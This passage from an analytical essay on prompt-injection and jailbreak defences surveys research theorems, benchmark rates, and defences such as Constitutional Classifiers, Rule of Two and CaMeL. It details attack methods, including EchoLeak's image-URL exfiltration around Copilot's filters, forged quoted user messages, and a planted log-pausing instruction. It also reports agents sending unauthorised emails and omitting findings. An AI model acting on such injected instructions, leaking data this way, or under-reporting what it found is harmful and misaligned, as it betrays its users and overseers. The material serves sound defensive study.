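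Extra reasoning made little difference to jailbreaks on ambiguous topics, but Zaremba and colleagues don't regard this as a real failure of robustness, because the attacker's reworded questions may ask only for information that their policy allows. More reasoning could also help the attacker at first. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer to a sum. The model couldn't do this with very little reasoning, so attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased, until the success rate peaked and fell towards zero.

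Later work suggests that reasoning adds to a model's existing robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped more when the model was already robust, for example from adversarial training, and that differences in model size did not explain this. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that the benefit reversed if the intermediate reasoning became accessible, with more reasoning consistently making models less robust.

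Agents can have a related weakness, because many of them search the web or run code partway through their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading passages into the reasoning of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked whether a passage was relevant to the question, the models usually answered correctly, and larger models did so more often. But when the same kind of passage appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue from it. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant passages, even when instructed to re-examine their reasoning.

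The researchers then used this method for jailbreaks, and the smallest models gave the fewest harmful answers. For one of the three model families, the trend with size reversed when the attack came in the user's message instead. The set-up is harsher than most injections because the hostile text appeared as if the model had written it, rather than as a tool's output. The results are still a problem for the capability-deficit view, which depends on models acting on what they notice, because the more capable models were better at noticing but sometimes acted worse.

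### What developers have bought against jailbreaks

The most heavily tested defence against jailbreaks adds safeguards without changing the model's own judgment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system, which uses separate classifiers to detect forbidden material. Their training data comes largely from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block, in this case mainly concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The data includes synthetic examples of harmful and harmless text, along with jailbreak attempts generated by an automated attacker.

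Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. It gave them ten questions, described how the defence worked, and asked them to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. The paper estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and presents the result as a successful defence.

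*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor designed to protect models in everyday use efficiently. Testers tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions, and a language model graded each answer against what an unprotected model would have said. The testers also reported how long each jailbreak took to develop, so Anthropic could judge the defence by how much it slowed attackers, which the early work on images had not done.

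To succeed, a jailbreak had to be universal, and one that extracted a single answer or several vague ones did not count. That high standard makes sense if the fear is that somebody will get step-by-step help with a weapon, but a prompt injection needs to work only once to leak a password.

Persistent users can still jailbreak models without such protection. According to SC Media, Cisco tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. Cisco calls the attacks prompt injection, but they include role-play and attempts to obtain hate speech, so many are jailbreaks in the sense used here. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

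The conversations averaged about five prompts, so some of the difference may come from having more tries. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of five independent single prompts would succeed.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Five independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
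| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

If Cisco counted each conversation as one attack, repetition alone could explain the increase against Opus 4.6 and Grok. GPT-5.4 was much more vulnerable than repetition would predict, so gradual persuasion probably mattered there. Nova Micro was much less vulnerable than predicted, so the calculation can be badly wrong in either direction. Turning on reasoning cut Grok's attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, which fits the results from OpenAI's trial with human testers. Since Cisco tested the base models, its figures don't contradict the results for constitutional classifiers. According to SC Media, Cisco concluded that security has to come from outside the model.

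### Where an injection differs

Image classifiers improved for a decade but remained easy to fool, and larger language models weren't reliably more robust either, which supports the structural view. However, robustness rose wherever developers trained for it, and larger models benefited more from that training, which supports the capability-deficit view. This history is evidence against the idea that general progress alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't show that some injections will always succeed, because adversarial examples and jailbreaks differ from injections in important ways.

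Attackers of image classifiers usually knew the network's weights, could adjust thousands of pixel values very finely, and succeeded if the network gave any wrong label. Someone who plants text on a web page seldom has a commercial model's weights and has to cause one particular action, perhaps over several steps. Athalye and colleagues note that forcing a chosen label is strictly harder than causing any mistake. A 26% failure rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a guide to how often injections should succeed.

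Defenders of image classifiers also had an easier job because they knew exactly which changes the attacker could make. Mądry's method needs this set of permitted changes, *S*, because it searches the set for the worst attack. Nobody can write down such a set for an email, which may say anything. Zaremba and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks and compare the result to whack-a-mole, with developers training against known attacks while attackers find new ones. Even a complete solution for small changes to images would not define the set of attacks that an email could contain.

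Jailbreaks are closer to injections because both attacks are written in words and often target the same models. But in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The model has to decide how far to trust the only person giving it a task, and if that person hides a harmful purpose well enough, the request it sees may be one it should answer. An agent facing an injection can normally trust its user's request, so it can ignore the planted instruction without refusing the user anything, or ask the user if it is unsure.

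This should make injections easier to resist than jailbreaks for a model with good judgment. But classifiers, the best defence against jailbreaks, won't carry over easily to injections, because a classifier can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from the text alone, but not whether the user wanted an invoice forwarded. A provider can also suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, whereas the author of a malicious web page may have no account to suspend.

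GPT-5.6 Sol held up much better against FAR.AI's jailbreaks than against PromptArmor's injections, so current models may not yet benefit fully from having a trustworthy user during an injection attack.

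## Whether perfect judgment could end the problem

Most of the failures described so far are mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Even if training removed all of them and an agent drew every correct conclusion from what it read, an attacker could still succeed when the agent lacked a fact it needed.

### Two identical messages

Suppose a company's agent pays its invoices and receives a message, apparently from a regular supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving new account details. Suppliers do change banks, so the agent can't treat every such message as fraud. But a forger who has seen the supplier's earlier messages can copy their style and invoice numbers, and one who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can also write from the right address. The forged message may then match a genuine one word for word, in which case no agent, however intelligent, could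 tell from the message alone whether the supplier really opened that account.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this argument into a theorem. They compare two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information, including its memory, its past dealings and the results of any checks. In one situation the action is appropriate, while in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. Because the agent's information is the same, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. For the invoice, this means that

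P(pays the forger) + P(refuses the genuine supplier) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

An agent that never pays the forger always refuses the supplier, and one that decides by coin flip pays the forger half the time and refuses the supplier half the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it also applies to a human clerk.

Judgment still helps in choosing which mistake to risk. Suppose that one such message in 200 is a forgery, that paying a forger loses $20,000, and that holding up a genuine change costs $50. Accepting every message would then cost an average of $100 per message, while refusing every one would cost about $50. A perfect reasoner would therefore refuse them all, even though this would hold up a genuine change 199 times out of 200.

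However, the theorem applies only to deployments where such indistinguishable situations exist, which depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but they don't prove this.

### Which injections need more than common sense

Many of the injections described earlier are not like the forged invoice message, because the agent already had enough information to reject them.

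| Planted text | What would expose it | Does the agent already have this? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to resign, found while drafting an out-of-office reply | The user's request | Yes |
| A claim that the assistant may send an employee's address to an outside system | The user's request and ordinary knowledge of offices | Yes |
| A comment in a script telling the agent to upload a private key | The user's request | Yes |
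| A set-up step that downloads a malicious program | What the program does | Only if it can inspect the program |
| A claim that the department head has approved a refund | A record of the approval | Only if it can consult the record |
| New bank details from a supplier | Confirmation from the supplier | No |

*CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on suppressing injections, makes roughly the same distinction. In a tool hijack, the attacker gets the agent to use a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool but with a value the attacker supplied. A hijack can often be detected by comparing the action with the user's request, because the action has no place in the task. But paying the supplier is the task, and only the account number is wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can change a tool's arguments even when the agent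 follows no outside instructions. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would therefore not protect the company from the forger.

The refund example comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who also tested agents on emails where the user's wishes should have decided whether the agent replied. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, and the two emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one, the sender claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other the sender merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Some users asked the agent only to summarise their email, and others asked it to send replies.

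Two of Meta's injection classifiers, which were given only the emails, could barely distinguish the two versions. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might detect the false claim of authority, but it still couldn't determine whether a reply was appropriate without the user's request.

The agents had the user's request, which was enough to decide every case, but they often got it wrong. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. The SecAlign version, which Meta had trained to resist injections, sent one in 88.2% and 85.1%. These are failures of judgment, and better models could eliminate them without learning anything new about the sender.

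In other cases, the agent is unsure what its user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread in which a colleague made two requests, one within the agent's authority and one for an unapproved message to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had also said, in one sentence, that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two fell to zero. Sonnet had usually inferred this limit without being told, so better judgment can make up for some vagueness in a user's instructions, but an agent can't work out who owns a bank account by judgment alone.

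### Bad behaviour that training leaves behind

Several other theorems appear to rule out a perfectly secure model. The best known is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). It treats the text a model produces as a mixture of two components:

P = *α*P₋ + (1 − *α*)P₊.

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt shifts weight towards whichever component was more likely to have written it. If each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by about *e*^*β*, a long enough series of such sentences will make it dominate, however small *α* was. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

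(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within a margin *ε* of the bad component's.

Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 5 to 20 for *β* and 18 to 30 for log 1/*α*. If *β* is 10, log 1/*α* is 20 and *ε* is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences suffice. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence. Wolf and colleagues therefore conclude that training that reduces a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against hostile prompts.

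The proof makes strong assumptions about the bad component, which must have some initial weight, remain distinguishable from the good one as the prompt grows, and behave badly after every possible prompt. Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but a model can produce an occasional bad output without having a persistently bad component. An agent with ideal judgment might have no such component, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

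The main theorem also assumes that the attacker writes the entire prompt, as in a jailbreak, whereas an injection usually arrives after a system prompt and a user's request. Another theorem, which needs additional assumptions, covers models with fixed instructions at the start of the prompt. In that case, the length of attacker text that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could therefore offer some protection.

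The proof constructs its hostile prompts by sampling from the bad component, which a real attacker can't isolate. Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly, and its sentences changed the ordinary chat model's behaviour. But they tested for disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, and getting a model to sound disagreeable is much easier than getting an agent to complete a theft.

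### Limits on judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask in *LLM Censorship* whether any mechanism can reliably block text based on its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial. A filter that had to recognise all malicious programs would face this limit.

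Rice's theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a judge that is right about every program. An agent could run only the programs it can show to be safe, though it would then decline some harmless ones. It could respond to the malicious download in the table this way.

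Glukhov and colleagues prove another result that does hold for text of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its output in any way a user requests, and the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking output could then be a forbidden text in code, so a filter that must catch every encoded version has to allow everything or block everything. This mainly concerns users who extract forbidden material from a model. It could also matter for injections if a hijacked agent encoded stolen data before sending it out, because a scanner might not recognise it. But the result doesn't show that the agent would obey the attacker, and Glukhov and colleagues don't claim a matching result for inputs.

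Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can get a harmful request past a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. The attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve, then hides the puzzle in the choice of words in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter has to judge the prompt without solving it and can't distinguish it from an innocent one.

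The result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on a model built specially to solve the puzzles and obey them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They show that a fast filter can't protect every model, which leaves open how well filters protect the models companies sell. The theorem places no limit on judgment inside the model. If anything, it supports the capability-deficit view, because Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence.

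### Two theorems about prompt injection

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper, meaning a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that a wrapper can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every prompt safe.

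A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave a prompt on the boundary unchanged, because its output can't jump as a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe. That prompt is exactly at the threshold, so it doesn't count as safe. If the danger rises steeply enough beyond the boundary, some clearly unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after the wrapper processes them.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Lean can't verify that the assumptions fit real defences, and many don't. For example, text consists of separate tokens, so it doesn't change gradually as the proofs assume. For a finite set of prompts, they show only that a wrapper which makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A defence could do this by replacing every attack with a blank page, which would affect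 few users. The theorem also excludes training, filters that reject prompts and review by a person, so it doesn't address what a model with perfect judgment could do.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, require that a model's decisions, such as whether to use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how its author encoded it. A model would violate this requirement if it refused a request in plain English but granted the same request in base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits.

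Their argument starts from the shared processing behind the architectural claim. If a judge sees only a model's internal representation of some text, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible rate of error in deciding which it came from is

½(1 − TV),

where TV measures the difference between the two sets of representations. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Pant and colleagues assume that the representations overlap to some extent, so the error can't be zero. They add that a request has endless possible wordings, while training can cover only a finite number. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore can't guarantee correct behaviour on all the others.

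That is a sound reason to deny that training provides a guarantee. But Pant and colleagues also conclude that perfect prevention is impossible, which doesn't follow, because a model might handle the remaining wordings correctly even though nobody can prove it from the training examples. Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two small models, and both refused every time. The attacks changed the length and phrasing of the replies, which shows that untrusted text influenced the models but not that it could take control of them.

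The theorem does not cover designs that enforce a separation, such as a program outside the model that decides which tools it may use. Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, as an early example of the separation they want. Some injections still worked against ASIDE, so a design can fall outside the theorem without being secure. The property they want also would not protect the company from a forged invoice message, because the forged and genuine messages mean the same thing and an agent that responded only to meaning would treat them alike.

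None of these proofs shows how often attacks succeed or how much effort an attack takes. The formula from Wolf and colleagues comes closest, but it gives only the number of sentences in a successful prompt, not the work needed to find them. An attack that exists in principle might take a minute to find, or too long to be practical.

### Checking, asking and declining

Instead of deciding from the message alone, the invoice agent could phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records, ask its user, or leave the old bank details in place until somebody confirms the change. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity by giving the agent different information in the two situations, so their theorem no longer applies.

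In the earlier example, if a phone call cost $10 and always revealed whether a message was genuine, calling would be much cheaper than accepting or refusing every message. It would still be the best choice if it missed one forgery in ten, since the expected losses would add only $10 per message. An agent with good judgment would also know to call about the few changes of bank account each month, but not about the hundreds of routine payments. Defenders of the capability-deficit view can therefore claim that a good agent would recognise what it doesn't know and find out.

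A check works only if the attacker can't supply the answer. Calling the number in the suspicious message would be useless, and so would emailing a supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls. A cryptographic signature shows that the sender holds the supplier's key, but the sender may have stolen it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that each verification method covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

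In another experiment, a language model attacked an email agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker made up to three series of 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails it had not refined. Its most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The agent had flagged a cruder version as an injection, but it accepted the invented quotation as the user's words.

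This shows the danger of trusting a channel that an attacker can write to, but it is weak evidence about agents that can consult their users. The system prompt instructed the agent to send any email it judged appropriate without asking first. Asking the user through the normal chat could have exposed the forgery, since the user would know whether the quoted message was real.

Questions take up the user's time, however. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, which leaves part of the judgment to them. For an invoice, the user may not know the supplier's bank details either, and would have to make the phone call that the agent didn't. If the agent asks too often, people may start approving requests without reading them. Asking less often would save time, but the agent would make more decisions without the facts it needs.

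Past dealings with a sender can reduce an agent's need to ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents some authority to act for a particular sender, who then asked for something beyond that authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when it had no history with the sender, and in 7.0% after the sender had made one to ten legitimate requests. Compliance fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%. But an attacker who can influence the early exchanges may be able to teach the agent the wrong limits.

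An agent must also notice a problem and report it before anyone can help. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, neither obeyed the injections, but the ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. Training against injections probably caused the lower rate. Anthropic suspected the same cause when early versions of Opus 4.5 left out things they had found.

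Attackers can exploit even the simplest option, declining to act. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines planted warnings that make an agent refuse legitimate work. Telling agents to put caution first backfired most in the models that were initially most robust. A rival could use a planted warning to stop a supplier's payments without stealing anything. The paper proposes that agents verify a warning's source before refusing, which again requires a source the attacker can't forge.

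Developers can also take the decision away from the agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an agent can be secure, whatever its model does, if reading untrusted text immediately and permanently removes the tools an injection could misuse. Secure here means that an injection can't cause any leak that a reference agent couldn't also produce. The proof covers injections that each request a single tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance, and excludes some cases, such as a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret.

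This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it has the same drawback as the rule David C likes, which lowers an agent's privileges when it reads a stranger's text. An invoice agent would lose its payment tool when it read any supplier's message. A company could instead let the agent pay only accounts on an approved list that it can't change. This resembles Hardy's remedy, since each permission to pay would name the account it covers. The forged message alone could not then redirect a payment, but whoever maintains the list would still have to find out whether the supplier had really changed banks.

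## What a small failure rate costs an agent with private data and outside contact

Limiting payments to approved bank accounts protects a company even when a forger fools its invoice agent. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the agent can reach as well as how often it obeys injected instructions, so two people who agree on an agent's attack success rate can still disagree about whether it is safe enough to use.

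### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The agent must have data worth stealing, and the attacker uses the untrusted content to give it instructions. If the agent can't communicate externally, it may still obey those instructions and gather the data, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

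The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from the web, or show its user a link to click, can pass on stolen information in the web address. A tool for reading email supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that supplied both of these and a way to send data out. It could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

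In June 2025, Willison listed 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers had shown such attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can only do this for a combination of tools it controls. Many users now connect tools from several makers to one agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and may give the agent all three parts of the trifecta without noticing.

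### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. It reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
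2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer containing an image, with sensitive details from the documents in the image's web address.
4. The employee's software tries to display the image and so requests that address, which delivers the details to the attacker.

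Microsoft had two more defences against the last step. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the other allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers found a form of link that the first defence missed, and got around the second by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

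Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but the software that displayed its answers gave it a way to send data out, the third part of the trifecta. A designer who looked only for the obvious ways to send data out might have missed it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of an injection to take data from an AI system in production, although Willison's list includes earlier demonstrations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Such scores reflect what an attacker could do, but they are little help in estimating how often anyone will try or how much a victim would lose.

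The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The attacker hid text in an email instructing the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers tested the attack repeatedly and reported that it worked every time. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own records.

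### Harm that sends nothing out

The trifecta is a test for whether an agent can be used to steal data, but an agent can also do serious harm without revealing anything. It might delete files, pay the wrong supplier or change a setting. These attacks require only that the agent reads untrusted content and has the power to take such actions.

In October 2026, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described such a case to Clubic, a French technology site. A company used AI agents to search its security logs for attacks. Attackers put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent read this in the logs and obeyed, and a later message told it to start recording again. Merveille didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. The agent he described would have been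 just as vulnerable without outside contact.

### Expected losses

The cost of a given success rate can be estimated with a simple formula. The expected loss per day is

*h* × *p* × *L*,

where *h* is the number of hostile items the agent reads per day, *p* is the share of them that succeed, and *L* is the average loss from a success.

Suppose an agent reads 200 emails and web pages a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, so *h* is 0.2. Suppose also that 1% of hostile items succeed and each success costs $5,000. These figures are invented, although 1% lies between Claude Opus 5's rates in coding and in the browser without safeguards. The table shows what happens when a better model cuts the success rate to 0.1% and its user then trusts it with more.

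| Agent | Hostile items per day | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 1% | $5,000 | $10 |
| Better model, same job | 0.2 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $1 |
| Better model, reads ten times as much | 2 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $10 |
| Better model, can do ten times the harm | 0.2 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $10 |
| Better model, both | 2 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $100 |

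Either kind of extra trust cancels the tenfold improvement, and both together make the user's expected loss ten times what it was at the start. This could well happen, because people will probably give an agent more access once they hear that it has become safer. It isn't an argument against better models, though, because an agent that reads ten times as much presumably does more useful work for the same expected loss as before.

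An average of $1 a day also describes a risk that almost nobody experiences as $1 a day. An agent that meets 0.2 hostile items a day meets 73 a year. If each succeeds independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁷³ ≈ 7%,

compared with 52% at the original rate of 1%. Most users of the better model would lose nothing, and an unlucky few would lose $5,000 or more. A company with a million such users would see about 200 successful attacks a day. They might not arrive evenly, since one injection that works on every copy of the agent could produce thousands in an afternoon.

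Attackers respond to all three quantities in the formula, which treats them as fixed. If injections rarely succeed, fewer criminals will send them, and *h* may fall along with *p*. If agents gain control of bank accounts, *h* may rise. Published success rates come mostly from skilled attackers or selected attacks, so the typical hostile email would probably succeed less often.

Leaving out *h* can make a success rate sound more informative than it is. Merveille cited an index from Lakera, a Check Point subsidiary, which sends about 3,000 malicious requests to each of 128 models. The best, Grok 4.7, gave in to 8.3% of them and the worst to 62%. He compared this to getting into a car with an 8% chance of hitting a tree. But the car's risk is per journey, while the index measures risk per malicious request. At 0.2 hostile items a day, an 8.3% rate would mean one successful attack about every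 60 days. That would still be unacceptable, but an agent that read only its owner's files would have the same score on the index and almost no successful attacks.

### Whether agents have gained more access

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much access agents had in 2026 compared with earlier years, or how many hostile items they read. The claim that growing trust has cancelled the gains in robustness is therefore plausible but untested.

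One sign of growing trust is that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for customers on three of its plans, as Willison noted in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Auto mode removes some human checks by letting the agent take many actions without asking the user. But it doesn't necessarily give the agent access to more data, and its classifier may catch attacks that a tired user would approve.

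Evidence about real losses is just as thin. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, and the attack on the logging agent is an anecdote from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The lack of known victims may mean that few criminals use injections, or that victims don't notice them. For example, few people who saw a broken image in a Copilot answer would have reported it to the police.

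### Meta's Rule of Two

People who think some injections will always succeed try to limit what a successful one can do. The UK's NCSC gives this advice in general terms, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns it into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
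- It can change state (alter files or settings, for example) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply another reliable check.

The rule is based partly on Willison's trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers changes that don't send data out. Merveille's logging agent read text written by strangers, had access to a security system and could change what that system recorded, so the rule would have required the agent to be supervised.

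Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. Its designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which keeps most injections out. The designer could instead run it in a test environment with no real data, where an injection would achieve nothing, or let it read everything but send messages only to trusted people or after the user approves a draft. Each version is safer but less useful than the assistant most people would want, which reads a stranger's question, finds the answer in old emails and replies.

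An agent can sometimes avoid this loss by changing its permissions partway through a task. It might search the web with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. Anything it read on the web could still mislead it, but could no longer make it send the files to anyone. This works for a research report, but not for a task that has to alternate between the web and the files.

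Meta acknowledges that a background process can't easily wait for a person's approval. Meta also presents the rule as temporary, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, so a supporter of the capability-deficit view could follow it for now and expect to drop it later.

### How CaMeL confines untrusted text

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three parts of the trifecta but controls how untrusted text can influence its actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

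A "privileged" model receives the request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it can't add a step to the program.

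It could still return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models in 2023, and DeepMind's researchers pointed out that his version had this flaw. CaMeL fixes it by having the interpreter, the software that runs the program, record where every value came from. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow messages to known contacts and require the user's approval for anyone else.

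These records are called capabilities (the Ca in CaMeL). The design resembles Hardy's remedy for the compiler, and neither needs the deputy to be clever. CaMeL decides whether to allow an action by checking the particular values involved, much as Hardy's compiler would have needed a separate permission for each file.

Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that CaMeL seemed "an important advance", and Willison called it the first credible remedy he had seen that didn't simply add more AI. But CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data for an agent to use. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal tracking. The success rate fell to zero in a strict mode that also tracks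 indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that determines which step comes next. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define outside a test.

DeepMind's researchers said they had not solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admitted that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

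### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL's published results showed it solving 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other teams found a much larger gap.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 62.5% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 86.0% to 42.5%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacker that adapted its injections. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it did the most damage to ordinary work on four of the five models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the results imply that it reduced the share of tasks completed from 70% to about 40%.

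Part of the disagreement may come from how each team described the tools. An ordinary agent sees a tool's result before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the result beforehand, so it must already know the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, explains that AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave the format out and that CaMeL's original evaluation had to add it. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, but it might be a bigger one for a company with hundreds of poorly documented tools. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that CaMeL is also slow, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

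Better documentation won't help if the user asks the agent to follow a plan written in outside text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, and a planner that can't read the list has no way to write the steps. Ordinary agents are also most vulnerable to attack on such requests. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini with a fixed injection, it succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks of this kind, 63.9% when the request named the action but left details such as the amount to a file, and 43.3% when the request specified everything. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended work, Du and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68.3%.

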